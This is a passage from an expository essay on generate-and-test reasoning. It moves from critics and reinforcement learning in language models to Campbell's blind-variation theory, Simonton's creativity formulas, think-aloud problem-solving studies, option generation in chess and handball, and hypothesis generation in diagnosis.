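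Trained critics such as DeepSeekMath-V2 and OSVerify narrow the gap a little because they judge proofs written in ordinary language. But their training data depended on mathematicians largely agreeing on whether a proof is correct once somebody points out an error. Experts who disagree about a school reform cannot supply labels of the same quality. Even if they agreed, they might have to wait decades for the evidence, as with the preschool programme in Michigan.

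### Training on verified answers

A critic's verdicts can also change the generator permanently. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used a simple version of this. They had a model write out its reasoning for many problems, trained it on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and repeated the process. Since then, developers have mostly used reinforcement learning, which makes the steps of successful attempts more likely and those of unsuccessful ones less likely. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek reports that this kind of training, with answers checked automatically, raised one model's score on a hard mathematics competition from about 16% to over 70%.

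Training a network on successful attempts is test incorporation by learning. The programmer of an eight queens program puts the rule about rows into the generator because she understands it. Training adjusts the network's weights until it produces more attempts like the successful ones, without anyone needing to understand what those attempts have in common. The condition that moves into the generator is therefore approximate, and the generator still needs a critic.

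Suppose a model finds one correct solution to a problem with probability 2% and a different correct solution with probability 1%, and is wrong the rest of the time. If training copied the critic's selection perfectly, the model would give the first solution two thirds of the time and the second one third of the time, and would never be wrong. Under this assumption, training can make solutions the model could already find more likely, but it cannot add new ones.

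Actual training differs from the picture in two ways. First, it may lose the rarer solution, because the more common one receives more reinforcement. Second, the model uses the same weights for every problem, so a step it learns on one problem may help it reach a solution to another that it would almost never have found before.

### Does training add new solutions?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, giving both many attempts at each problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds. In one comparison, each model had 1,024 attempts at each of the 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. The original model solved 23 problems, and the trained model solved 19, all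 of which the original had also solved. Yue and his colleagues concluded that current training methods make a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but somewhat narrow the range of problems it can solve.

One objection is that some of the correct answers may be lucky guesses. In that competition every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt only if another model also judged the reasoning correct. On this measure, the trained model stayed ahead however many attempts both had. But luck can't be the full explanation, because Yue and his colleagues had read some of the original models' solutions to the hardest problems and found valid reasoning for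 most of them. They also saw the original models catch up in programming, where a guess rarely passes the tests.

Another reply is that the training was too short or too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. The trained model usually solved some puzzles on which the original had failed every attempt. It improved most on tasks where the original model had been weakest. On some mathematical tasks the original already did well, the range of problems the model could solve shrank after training, as Yue and his colleagues had found.

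In a 2026 experiment, Yuksekgonul and colleagues kept training a model on a single problem as it made attempts. For comparison, they drew the same number of attempts from the model without this training and kept the best. The model that kept training found better constructions, some better than any previously known. This bears directly on the dispute because it means that, for a fixed number of attempts, training can produce solutions that sampling alone does not.

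Results in research mathematics support the same conclusion, but less strongly. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture of Erdős about distances between points, using a construction that many mathematicians found novel. Solutions like this were not in any textbook, so models of this kind do more than retrieve known answers. But nobody has shown what the same model would have produced before its training. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* suggests that current systems still largely combine known techniques, though it notes that this idea is not well defined.

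Part of the disagreement is about what "new" means. Suppose a solution needs ten steps, and the original model takes each correct step with probability 0.1. It finds the whole solution about once in ten billion attempts. If training raises the probability of each step to 0.5, the model finds it about once in 1,000. One could say that training only made an existing solution more likely, since its probability was never zero, but the solution is new in practice to anyone who could not run billions of attempts with the original model.

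### A loop within one text

In the systems described so far, the critic usually judges complete candidates, but it can also judge each step of the reasoning. In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) have a language model propose one step at a time. One score estimates whether the step is correct, and another estimates whether the reasoning so far is likely to reach the right answer. Both are necessary because a step that only restates the problem is correct but makes no progress.

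The method multiplies the two scores and uses the product as the probability of accepting a step, because always keeping the highest-scoring step would favour steps that the critic overrates. A step with scores of 0.8 and 0.5 has a 40% chance of acceptance. If the step is rejected, the model proposes another, up to five in all. If all five are rejected, the method picks one of them at random, with better steps more likely to be picked. The system writes several complete solutions in this way and takes the most common answer. On average, over five sets of problems, this was more accurate than voting without a critic or always choosing the steps the critic scored highest.

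Reasoning models, such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1, can run the loop without a separate critic, in the text they write before answering. Suppose the task is to make 24 from the numbers 4, 7, 8 and 8, using each once. The model might write that 4 × 8 = 32 and 32 − 8 = 24, then write that this fails because it leaves out the 7. It can then start again from the original numbers. Dividing 8 by 8 gives 1, taking 1 from 7 gives 6, and 6 × 4 = 24, which uses every number. The failed attempt stays in the text, so the model is less likely to repeat it.

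The weakness that Huang and his colleagues found remains, because the same network still proposes and checks. But training on verified answers rewards a model for detecting its own mistakes whenever this leads to the right result, and the models of 2023 had little such training. Some answers are also easy to check even when the problem is hard for the model to solve. Confirming that the last line of the example makes 24 takes only addition and multiplication.

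Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) studied where these habits come from in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*. They gave two small models, Qwen and Llama, the same reinforcement learning on puzzles like this one. Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%. Even before training, Qwen sometimes checked its results and went back after a failure, while Llama seldom did. The researchers then trained Llama on examples of checking and backtracking before the same reinforcement learning, and it did as well as Qwen. Examples that ended in a wrong answer worked about as well as those that ended in the right one.

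## Blind variation and selection as a theory of thought

Systems built on language models show that generate-and-test can solve many hard problems. In 1960 the American psychologist Donald Campbell made a much stronger claim, that all gains in knowledge come from a process of this kind, which he called blind variation and selective retention. Cziko's *Without Miracles* extends the idea from thinking to the immune system, the developing brain, science and culture.

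### Campbell's argument

Suppose a doctor is treating an infection. Three antibiotics usually work against it, but she doesn't know which will work for this patient. Campbell's argument applies to her case as follows.

1. To gain knowledge is to learn something one did not know before. The doctor wants to learn which drug will cure this patient.
2. Only what she already knows can guide her choice. Her training rules out hundreds of other drugs.
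3. She can't use knowledge that she has yet to gain, so her choice among the three drugs is blind.
4. A blind choice may well be wrong. To find the right drug reliably, she has to be able to try different ones (variation), tell whether each has worked (selection) and remember the result (retention).

Nobody can use information they do not have, so it is hard to deny that her choice is blind. Cziko considers whether this makes the whole claim true by definition. He quotes the reply that people could conceivably gain knowledge in other ways, such as through prayer. Campbell was also arguing against the many philosophers who had thought that the mind passively absorbs regularities from experience.

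The weak point is the step from blindness to trial and error, because people can get new information without proposing candidates. A laboratory might find that the bacteria carry a gene that makes two of the three drugs useless. Cziko himself gives the example of pushing a blank key into a lock and using the marks the lock leaves on it to cut the key. Someone who reads the marks gets the shape from the lock, without trying one key after another. Cziko calls this instruction, and concedes that Campbell goes too far if he means that every process that produces such a fit works by selection. But he maintains that selection must first have produced any process capable of instruction.

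### What "blind" means

Campbell gave several conditions for blindness instead of one exact definition. For instance, a correct trial should be no more likely at one point in the series than at another, and a trial should not use the direction of an earlier error. The example of the safe with a million settings helps distinguish blindness from some ideas that people confuse with it.

- Blind trials need not be random. A burglar who tries the settings in numerical order leaves nothing to chance, but he is blind because the order has nothing to do with the right setting.
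- They need not be equally likely. If the burglar is fond of the number 7 and starts with settings that contain it, he is still blind, unless the owner is fond of it too.
- They need not be unguided. If he knows that the owner used a date, he can ignore everything except the 36,525 dates in a century. He is blind only in choosing among those.

A random choice need not be blind either. The burglar could write settings on slips of paper, put the owner's birthday on half of them, and draw one from a hat.

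The dates example shows that blindness comes in degrees. Identifying one setting from a million takes about 20 bits of information. Knowing that the setting is a date supplies about 5 of them, and trial and error has to supply the other 15.

Some searches don't fit Campbell's conditions. When a player guesses a number and hears "too high" or "too low", each new guess uses the direction of the last error. Campbell thought such a process must contain a blind search at some other level. That search is hard to find in this game, unless it took place when somebody first worked out the method.

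He also discussed the Logic Theorist, which preferred steps that made an expression more similar to its target. He thought this rule contained some knowledge about proofs and that the program was blind beyond that knowledge. *Blind Variation as Heuristics that May Fail?*, a blog post, disputes a broader reading, in which a program that mechanically follows a heuristic is still blind because the heuristic might be wrong. On that reading, a surgeon whose operation succeeded 99% of the time would still be working blindly. It seems better to ask how much of the information came from earlier knowledge and how much from the trials.

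### Foresight as the result of earlier selection

Campbell argued that behaviour that doesn't look like trial and error can still depend on earlier trial and error. Someone who enters a strange room sees the door on the far side and walks to it. In Campbell's account, evolution produced eyes by blind variation and selection, and looking now replaces the slower method of bumping into things. A doctor's knowledge of antibiotics similarly goes back to trials in laboratories and on earlier patients.

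Principia Cybernetica's *The Principle of Blind Variation* (1991) follows Campbell in tracing all apparent foresight to earlier blind variation, but presents this as a postulate. *The trial-and-error method*, from the same project, makes a weaker claim even about evolution. According to this page, the success of evolutionary theory shows that blind variation is sufficient to explain the facts, but not that it is necessary. Guided variation would also lead to evolution, as long as something eliminated the failures and kept the successes.

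Even if Campbell was right about the origin of all foresight, his answer leaves the theory explaining how knowledge came to exist, but not how someone uses it to solve the problem in front of them. A doctor with twenty years' experience may go straight to the right drug because she remembers the result of trials that happened long ago, many of them to other people.

### Dennett and the law of effect

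The philosopher Dennett (1981) reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in "Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away", an essay in *Brainstorms*. The law of effect is Thorndike's principle that animals repeat actions that bring a reward. Dennett starts by arguing that an economist can explain prices by assuming that buyers and sellers are intelligent, but a psychologist can't explain intelligence by assuming it. If she says that a man recognises his aunt because some part of his brain recognises her image, she still has to explain how that part recognises it.

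Natural selection avoids this difficulty because it explains well-designed bodies without assuming a designer. Dennett extends the explanation to behaviour in stages. Selection among animals explains fixed behaviour, such as how a spider builds its web, and selection among one animal's own actions explains what Thorndike's cats learned. To explain how people reject a bad plan without carrying it out, he supposes that they have an "inner environment", a part of the brain that reinforces some possible actions and not others. Evolution would favour animals whose inner environment usually agreed with the outside world, because they would learn faster and more safely. The inner environment, in Karl Popper's phrase, "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". It is the critic in a generate-and-test loop, and none of its parts has to be intelligent.

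Dennett argues that generate-and-test can help to explain intelligence, and that every adequate theory of learning must include it. A system that learns ends up with a new design, and must get the information in that design from somewhere. If a programmer supplied the information, or the old design already guaranteed it, the system has not really learned. Otherwise, the new design depends partly on something arbitrary, such as a chance event or what the senses happen to take in. Arbitrary changes would improve the design only by luck, so the system has to use information it already has to reject the bad ones.

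This last step does not follow, because a system can use arbitrary inputs without accepting some and rejecting others. Suppose a woman's first three journeys to a new job take 40, 50 and 45 minutes. She takes the average and expects the next one to take 45. She has learned from events she did not control, but she proposed no candidates. Backpropagation, a standard way of training neural networks, is similar. It calculates from each error how to adjust the network's weights, whereas a selective method would try out changes and keep those that helped. Cziko also counts backpropagation as instruction, though he points out that a network can get stuck and need a fresh start from random weights.

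Dennett also argues that if artificial intelligence researchers study every possible kind of intelligence, and all their learning programs need generate-and-test, then every mind that learns needs it too. He admits that the first premise rests on assumptions that nobody can prove, including Church's thesis, which says roughly that a computer can carry out any procedure made up of definite steps. The second premise rests on his argument about new designs, so the example of the average counts against it as well. The ban on presupposing intelligence does not single out generate-and-test either, because adding up a column of figures also consists of steps that require no intelligence.

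Dennett could reply that evolution or schooling had to produce the ability to take averages. In the essay he argues similarly that if a generator proposes only good candidates, its selectivity can eventually be traced to an earlier process of generate-and-test. He concludes that we can't tell by inspection whether Einstein created his insights while thinking or owed them to earlier processes, and that little depends on the answer. But a psychologist who wants to know what happens between reading a problem and solving it needs that answer. *Towers and Trees* (Godfrey-Smith, 2025) describes how Dennett later defended generate-and-test as the one pattern underlying all adaptive improvement.

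### Simonton's formal version

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton has spent decades developing Campbell's theory. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, describes each idea by three numbers between 0 and 1. The initial probability, p, measures how readily the idea comes to mind (it is not the success rate that p stood for earlier). The utility, u, measures how well the idea turns out to work. The prior knowledge, v, measures how well the person knew that utility in advance. An idea is blind to the extent that v is close to 0. From these numbers he defines two more:

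sightedness = puv

creativity = (1 − p)u(1 − v).

Suppose a man can't open a jar and has three ideas. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

| Idea | p | u | v | Sightedness | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run hot water over the lid | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.648 | 0.018 |
| Put a rubber band round the lid | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.729 |
| Chill the jar in the fridge | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

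The hot water is routine because it comes to mind at once and he has good reason to expect it to work. The rubber band and the fridge have the same p and v, so before he tries them he has no reason to prefer one to the other. He has to test them to find out that the rubber band gives him a grip and the fridge is useless. The next time a lid sticks, he will think of the rubber band immediately and know that it works, so its sightedness will be high and its creativity close to zero.

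In *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, Simonton (2013) argues that creativity is inversely related to sightedness. The two can coexist at a modest level, as when an idea with p = 0.5, u = 1 and v = 0.5 scores 0.25 on both. But because creativity includes the factor 1 − v, an idea can score high on creativity only if the person knew little about its value beforehand.

Simonton takes this as proof that creativity requires blind variation, but his definition of creativity already includes that requirement. Suppose an engineer works out an unusual shape for a bridge from the forces it has to bear, so that by the time she has the design she is almost sure it will stand. With p = 0.1, u = 1 and v = 0.9, her design scores only 0.09, though most people would call it creative. Simonton defends his definition by comparing it with the rule that a patentable invention must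 be new, useful and non-obvious. But that rule concerns what would be obvious to other people with ordinary skill in the field, and an invention can surprise them even if the inventor knew it would work.

The theory also makes testable predictions. Creative people should produce many useless ideas for each good one, and their ideas should not improve steadily, so they will sometimes return to one they had put aside. Simonton finds both patterns in Picasso's sketches for *Guernica*. He accepts that single cases can't confirm the theory, and that it would be false as a general theory of exceptional creativity if highly creative people usually got their best ideas at the first attempt. A large and representative collection of documented cases would be a better test.

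### The critics

The American psychologist Robert Sternberg objected that creative people direct their thinking towards goals, and called the theory closer to a religious faith than to science. Simonton replies that blind variation demands unusual determination, because most attempts fail. This shows that the theory leaves room for goals, but it doesn't settle whether goals also influence which ideas people have, which would reduce the need for blind search.

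Subrata Dasgupta, among others, rejected the idea that creativity is a Darwinian process. In his reply, Simonton largely concedes the point. He had introduced the word "Darwinian" himself and had treated blind variations as random, although Campbell did neither. The philosopher Alexander Bain had proposed a similar theory of invention in 1855, four years before Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. After this reply, critics can no longer object to the theory because of its analogy with evolution, but the reply provides no new evidence that creative people search blindly.

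Gabora (2013) argues that Picasso's sketches were not rival candidates for a single selection, because each sketch changed the standards by which he judged the next. Similarly, a woman furnishing a room might like orange curtains until she buys a pink sofa. Simonton's general answer is that selection can work on ideas one at a time, as it does when an animal learns from rewards. This addresses the order of the sketches but not the changing standards. If Picasso's aims shifted, a later sketch that looks worse by the standards of the finished painting may have been a deliberate step towards a different painting, so the lack of steady improvement would be weak evidence that he was working blindly.

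The philosopher Maria Kronfeldner argues that people's hypotheses are not blind, because existing knowledge guides them. Simonton replies that she treats blindness as all or nothing, when an idea can be partly guided and partly blind. He is right, since the burglar who knows that the combination is a date must still guess which date. But his reply makes the theory much weaker, because hardly anybody would deny that people are sometimes unsure whether a new idea will work. The remaining dispute is over how much trial and error contributes to problem solving.

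### Do creators' hit rates improve?

In the 1980s Simonton proposed that the share of a creative person's works that succeed stays constant over time, so people who produce more works have proportionally more successes and more failures. He later called this the equal-odds rule. If creative people gained foresight with experience, one might expect the share to grow. Aaron Kozbelt's 2008 study of classical composers and Richard Hass and Robert Weisberg's 2009 study of two American songwriters both challenged the rule. Simonton now accepts that a link between quantity and quality does not imply a constant success rate.

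He also says the rule was never a proper test of Campbell's theory, which concerns individual thoughts. A symphony contains many ideas, and the composer has already selected them by the time the public hears it.

Even a rising hit rate would be ambiguous, because it could come from better ideas or from better criticism. Suppose that 10% of the pieces a composer writes are good throughout his life. When he is young, he publishes all the good ones and 30% of the bad ones, so 27% of what he publishes is good. Later he still publishes all the good ones but only 10% of the bad ones, and the figure rises to 53%. He has become a better critic, but his generator has not changed. To tell the two causes apart, researchers would need the rejected pieces as well, and even a full set of drafts would leave out the ideas he never wrote down.

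### Babble and Prune

Creative people have often described their own thinking as a kind of generate-and-test. The poet Paul Valéry wrote that "it takes two to invent anything", one to make up combinations and the other to choose. The mathematician Henri Poincaré recalled a night when black coffee kept him awake and he felt ideas collide until pairs locked together. Dennett doubts Poincaré's report because he thinks people who observe their own thoughts always partly reconstruct them.

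*Babble*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a popular version of the theory, also based largely on self-observation. It divides thinking into two stages, Babble and Prune. Someone looking for the next word in a sentence first comes up with many words that pass a weak, local filter, such as being the right part of speech. A stronger filter then keeps a word only if the whole sentence reads well and the writer believes it. According to the post, people whose Prune is much stricter than their Babble end up with nothing to say, and should relax their Prune for a while.

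The post also appeals to the way babies learn to speak, claiming that they begin by making the sounds of every language and gradually drop those they do not need. This is doubtful, because young babies can distinguish many more speech sounds than they produce, and their babbling relies heavily on a few consonants such as b, d and m.

One commenter objected that Babble, the first stage, can't be random, because there are too many possible thoughts for random choice to find one that Prune would accept. The commenter proposed that Babble matches patterns learned from what Prune has accepted before. A person who rejects almost everything would then never learn to babble better. *Babble*'s author mostly agreed, and another reply added that useful filters eventually move from Prune into Babble, which is test incorporation.

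Campbell could accept the objection, since he never required blind trials to be random and would have regarded the learned patterns as the result of earlier selection. The objection matters more to a psychologist. If pattern matching reduces a vocabulary of 10,000 words to 20 plausible ones at each point in a sentence, it supplies about 9 of the 13 bits needed to choose a word, and Prune supplies only the remaining 4. An account of how people test their ideas would then leave most of that choice unexplained.

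## How people produce and choose candidates

Experiments can partly measure how much of the choosing happens before a person is aware of any options. Psychologists have recorded people talking as they solve problems, asked them to list their options in order, and written programs meant to follow the same steps.

### Thinking aloud

Newell and Simon asked people to say whatever came into their heads while they solved a problem, without stopping to explain it. One problem was the letter puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, with the hint that D is 5. Each letter stands for a different digit, so there are 362,880 ways to assign the other nine digits. Trying them all at five a minute would take about 50 days, but many people solve the puzzle in ten minutes or less. Simon and Newell (1971) explain in *Human Problem Solving* that people can do this by starting where the arithmetic leaves the least choice.

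1. In the right-hand column, 5 + 5 = 10, so T is 0 and 1 carries over.
2. In the second column from the left, adding E to O gives O again. E must therefore be 0, or 9 with a carried 1. T is already 0, so E is 9.
3. L + L plus the carried 1 is odd, so R is odd. On the far left, 5 + G plus a carried 1 gives R, so R is at least 7. Since 9 is taken, R is 7 and G is 1.
4. A + A plus any carry ends in 9, so there must be a carry, and A is 4. L is then 8.
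5. The digits 2, 3 and 6 remain. N + 7 has to end in B, so N is 6, B is 3 and O is 2.

The sum is 526,485 + 197,485 = 723,970. Simon and Newell found that people who solve the puzzle fill in the digits in roughly this order. Someone who makes no mistakes hardly has to guess, because they can use the rules of addition to work out the next digit. This is another example of test incorporation, since the same rules could have been used only to check a finished sum.

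Newell and Simon used the recordings to work out how a particular person reached the answers, which the order of the answers doesn't show. *The Problems with Problem Solving* (Ohlsson, 2012) divides their method into four steps. Suppose a woman says that two Ls and a carried 1 make R, so R must be odd. The researcher first works out her problem space, which consists of the ideas she uses (digits, carries, odd numbers) and the moves she considers, such as adding a column or trying a digit. The researcher then turns her remarks into a path through this space and draws it as a problem-behaviour graph. Each point on the graph is a state of knowledge, meaning what she knows about the puzzle at that moment. Each line is a step to another state, and a new row begins whenever she goes back to an earlier one.

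Next, he looks for rules that would produce the path. If she always follows a discovery about a letter by turning to another column that contains it, he writes that down as a rule. Finally, he turns the rules into a program, runs it and compares its steps with hers. A separate rule for every remark would match the record perfectly but explain nothing, so he has to count how many rules the program needs as well as how many of her steps they cover.

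Simon and Newell reported that a few properties accounted for most of the behaviour they had observed in chess, logic proofs and puzzles. People take one step at a time, can keep only a few things in mind, and usually judge a step by comparing the result with the goal.

The recordings also showed that people are slow, passing through only about ten states of knowledge a minute. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a pile of discs from one peg to another, using a third peg and never putting a disc on a smaller one. Four discs have only 81 possible arrangements, which a person could visit in about eight minutes at that rate, yet adults find the puzzle hard. Most find five discs, with 243 arrangements, very difficult. Simon and Newell took this as a sign of how little trial and error people can manage or will tolerate.

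### Why psychologists dropped the method

Ohlsson, who trained in the method at Carnegie-Mellon University and used it in his own research, estimates that a single attempt at a problem can take 10 to 30 hours to analyse. Newell and Simon's account of one 20-minute attempt at DONALD + GERALD fills 95 pages, and Ohlsson needed 46 pages for a four-minute recording. Young researchers who needed publications therefore had good reason to do other work.

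More seriously, the analyses did not add up to general laws. In one of Ohlsson's puzzles, a child stacks six coloured blocks, and the solver must use five clues to work out which block is just below the blue one. Some people picture the whole tower and read off the answer, while others rule out one colour after another. Each strategy explains what one person did, but strategies cannot be averaged. Ohlsson tried to summarise a collection of them in a kind of grammar, but concluded that even this contained nothing general about problem solving. He now regards fitting programs to individual records as fitting a theory to "local and largely meaningless variations in data".

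The General Problem Solver did not provide a general theory of human problem solving, since people often work differently from it. In one puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. The psychologist James Greeno found in 1974 that people solve it in short runs of forward moves, without building the chain of subgoals that the program used.

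In the same puzzle, the way people judge moves can mislead them. A natural measure of progress is the number of people on the far bank. Halfway through, when four people are across, the only way forward is to bring two of them back, which lowers that number. Ohlsson thinks this is why even very clever people can get stuck for minutes.

Newell and others then looked for generality in the mechanisms that all thinking uses, such as working memory. This research succeeded but relied on tasks that take a few seconds at most. Ohlsson writes that problem solving becomes invisible at that scale, "like an elephant viewed from one inch away".

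Heuristic search is the part of the theory that survived. When people face an unfamiliar problem, they tentatively choose a step, judge its outcome, and change course if the outcome is bad. Ohlsson knows of no data against this and doubts that there could be any, because someone who does not know what to do will sometimes choose wrongly and can then only try something else or give up.

Ohlsson's argument has the same gap as Campbell's, because a person can also look for more information before choosing again. Since no result could contradict his theory, it also predicts little about how many wrong steps people take. Ohlsson calls the theory seriously incomplete because it does not explain where the problem space, the first candidates or the standards for judging them come from.

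### What chess masters look at

Chess suits this research because ratings measure a player's skill and computers can now evaluate almost any move. In *Thought and Choice in Chess*, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot (1978) asked why masters find good moves that weaker players overlook. He had started recording players thinking aloud before the Second World War, and his participants included some of the world's best.

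De Groot found that chess grandmasters examined about as many moves as strong but lesser players, yet chose much better ones. On one position, five grandmasters and five lesser players each examined between 30 and 35 moves on average, and both groups looked at most six or seven moves ahead, counting both sides' moves in both figures. Even grandmasters seldom looked at more than 100 continuations before deciding. Since the amount of search was so similar, most of the difference had to lie in which moves came to mind and how well the players judged the resulting positions.

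De Groot's similar search totals came from ten players and one position, which is a small basis for a general claim. Guillermo Campitelli and Fernand Gobet later gave players harder positions and more time, and some of the figures for search were ten times higher. They concluded that experts rely mainly on recognising patterns when a position is simple or time is short, and search extensively when a position is complicated and they have time. De Groot's results therefore don't show that search is unimportant to experts.

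De Groot also found that the players searched in a common pattern, which he called progressive deepening. A player followed one line of moves until he could judge the result, then went back to the position on the board and either started another line or looked further into the same one. Simon and Newell point out that a computer can search more efficiently if it keeps a list of promising positions and continues from whichever looks best. A person would have to memorise these positions, which takes five or ten seconds for each new item. Returning to the position on the board requires no memorising, so the human order of search seems to be a response to poor short-term memory.

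### Does the best option come first?

If skill comes from generating good candidates, strong chess players' first ideas should already be good. Klein, Wolf and colleagues (*Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess*, 1995) had grandmasters rate the moves that players considered. The first move a player thought of was usually much better than a legal move picked at random.

Joseph Johnson and Markus Raab studied the same question in handball, where players have little time to think. In *Take The First* (2003), they showed 85 players short scenes from matches and froze the picture. Each player immediately named an action for the person with the ball, listed other possibilities, and then chose the one they thought best. Players listed only a few options, and the first tended to be better than the later ones. They kept their first choice in about 60% of cases. Players who listed fewer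 options made better final decisions on average.

Johnson and Raab proposed that experienced people follow a rule called take-the-first: generate a few options and choose the first. Whether this is sensible depends on the critic as well as the generator. Suppose a player's first idea is good 60% of the time and his second 40% of the time, independently. If he always takes the first, 60% of his choices are good. If he compares the two and never misjudges them, 76% are good, but if he picks between them at random, only 50% are. Comparing is better than taking the first only if he picks the good idea more than about 69% of the time when exactly one of the two is good.

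Short lists are linked to good decisions, but this does not show that making fewer suggestions helps. An easy scene could produce both, because a player who sees an obvious pass has no reason to look for more. *When to blink and when to think* has a similar problem. Among its 54 handball players, those who preferred intuition chose faster and better than those who preferred to deliberate. But the experts were also the most intuitive, so their skill may explain the better choices.

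In *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?*, Medvegy and colleagues (2022) tested the rule on 34 chess players, most of whom they recruited at a university championship. The players had 15 seconds to choose a move, 45 seconds to list others, and four more minutes to make a final choice. Two grandmasters, helped by a computer, rated the moves from 1 (a blunder) to 5 (the best move).

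| Group | Players | Average rating | Moves listed | Average quality of moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masters | 10 | 2,506 | 3.58 | 3.75 |
| Experts | 14 | 2,227 | 3.04 | 3.26 |
| Advanced players | 10 | 1,659 | 2.75 | 2.60 |

The masters were the only group whose first moves were reliably better than their second and third. They also chose as well in 15 seconds as they did after the extra minutes, while the other groups improved with time. The masters listed slightly more moves than the others, though the difference could have been due to chance. Medvegy and colleagues had expected them to list slightly fewer.

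*Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent* (Raab, Klenk and colleagues, March 2026) reports an online repeat of the experiment with the same four positions and 92 players, mostly weaker than the masters. These players listed 2.2 moves on average. The first move scored slightly higher than the later ones, but again the difference could have been due to chance. Higher-rated players listed more moves, and this time the difference was clear on the two tactical positions, which called for exact calculation.

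The players kept their first move in 37.3% of cases. Raab and colleagues interpret this as use of take-the-first, but the figure seems too low for that. A player who picked at random from a list of 2.2 moves would keep the first about 45% of the time, or about 31% if the 2.2 excludes the first move. Raab and colleagues also conclude that quick choices were no worse than considered ones, but the experts gave moves chosen under time pressure an average rating of 2.32, compared with 2.93 for moves chosen without it, so most of these players seem to have been right to reconsider.

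In the two chess experiments, only very strong players tended to think of their better moves first. That conclusion rests on ten masters and four positions. Handball players below the very top level also did well with their first ideas, perhaps because a handball scene offers fewer sensible actions than a chess position.

### What brings an option to mind

Most everyday decisions come with no fixed list of options. Someone cooking for a guest with a nut allergy could make thousands of dishes but thinks of only a few. In 2019 Jonathan Phillips, Adam Morris and Fiery Cushman proposed that an option comes to mind because it is probable or has generally been valuable in the past. On this account, the cook first thinks of dishes he often makes and dishes that people have liked, and only then considers the allergy and rules out the ones with nuts.

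The proposal gives the generator and the critic different information. A cook choosing a dish for a guest can easily recall whether people have usually liked it, but working out whether it suits this guest takes more effort, so he does that for only a few candidates. As a result, he may never judge the ideal dish if he rarely cooks it and nobody has ever praised it.

In 2021, Morris, Phillips and two colleagues published nine experiments, with almost 4,000 participants in total, that tested the idea. Participants learned how valuable various items were in one setting, then chose among them in another setting with different rules. Items that had been valuable before came to mind more readily, even when their earlier value was irrelevant. Participants then chose among the few items that had come to mind, mainly by the new rules. These experiments are better evidence than a list of chess moves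 because the experimenters decided which items had been valuable and could change which were valuable later.

What comes to mind can also depend on both probability and value when people aren't choosing anything. Adam Bear, Cushman and others asked people for the first number that came to mind for quantities such as the hours of television a person watches in a day. The answers tended to fall between what people thought was average and what they thought was ideal. Because the ideal was lower than the average, someone who uses such numbers to estimate how much television people actually watch will guess too low.

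Language models show a similar bias. Sarath Sivaprasad and colleagues reported in 2025 that when a model gives an example of some quantity, its answers shift from the statistical average towards what it treats as ideal. Models may have this bias for a different reason than people do. Models learn from what people write, and people may write more about what they approve of.

People and language models differ more clearly in how many distinct candidates they can produce. In a 2024 study, Chenglei Si and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate about 4,000 research ideas on each topic, of which only about 200 were not duplicates. No person would list 4,000 ideas, but a model's list can contain far fewer distinct ideas than its length suggests. Expert reviewers rated the best of the model's ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. In a 2025 follow-up, 43 researchers each spent over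 100 hours carrying out an idea assigned to them. The scores of the model's ideas then fell much more than those of the human ideas. As critics, the reviewers had overrated untested candidates. Both experiments used a model that is now old, so they are weak evidence about the quality of current models' ideas.

### Few hypotheses and too much confidence

A doctor with a puzzling patient has to generate explanations rather than actions. *Memory Constraints on Hypothesis Generation and Decision Making* lists finding faults in nuclear power plants and auditing as other work that depends on generating explanations. Research in the 1970s found that doctors form their first hypotheses early and usually hold only about three to five at a time.

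In 2008 Rick Thomas, Michael Dougherty and colleagues published HyGene, a model of how people generate and judge hypotheses, such as a doctor's possible diagnoses. The patient's symptoms activate the doctor's memories of similar cases. Together these memories call up possible diagnoses, and those that were common among the similar cases are more likely to come up. A diagnosis joins a small set of leading candidates if it is stronger than the weakest one in the set. The size of the set depends on the doctor's working memory, and the doctor stops searching after failing a certain number of times to find anything better. To judge how likely one diagnosis is, the doctor compares its strength with the total strength of the set.

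This last step makes people too confident, because they ignore any diagnosis that is not in the set. Suppose four diagnoses have strengths of 8, 6, 4 and 2. A doctor who considers all four gives the first a probability of 8/20, or 40%. If she thinks of only the first two, she gives it 8/14, or 57%. If four doctors each judge a different diagnosis and compare it only with its strongest rival, their answers are 57%, 43%, 33% and 20%. These add up to 153%, though only one diagnosis can be right.

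People's estimates often add up to more than 100%. Dougherty and Jennifer Hunter found in 2003 that the excess was smaller for people with a larger working memory, as the model predicts. People also easily overlook what is missing. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start, and asked how often each kind of fault was to blame. People who saw the full diagram attributed about 8% of failures to "all other problems". Another group, who saw the diagram with several branches removed, should have attributed about 47% to that category to cover the missing causes, but attributed only 14%.

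Both results concern the critic as well as the generator. The people judging the car faults could have reasoned that the list was incomplete, even without thinking of the missing causes. A critic that only compares the candidates with one another cannot tell when the right answer is missing, so the best candidate will look convincing anyway.

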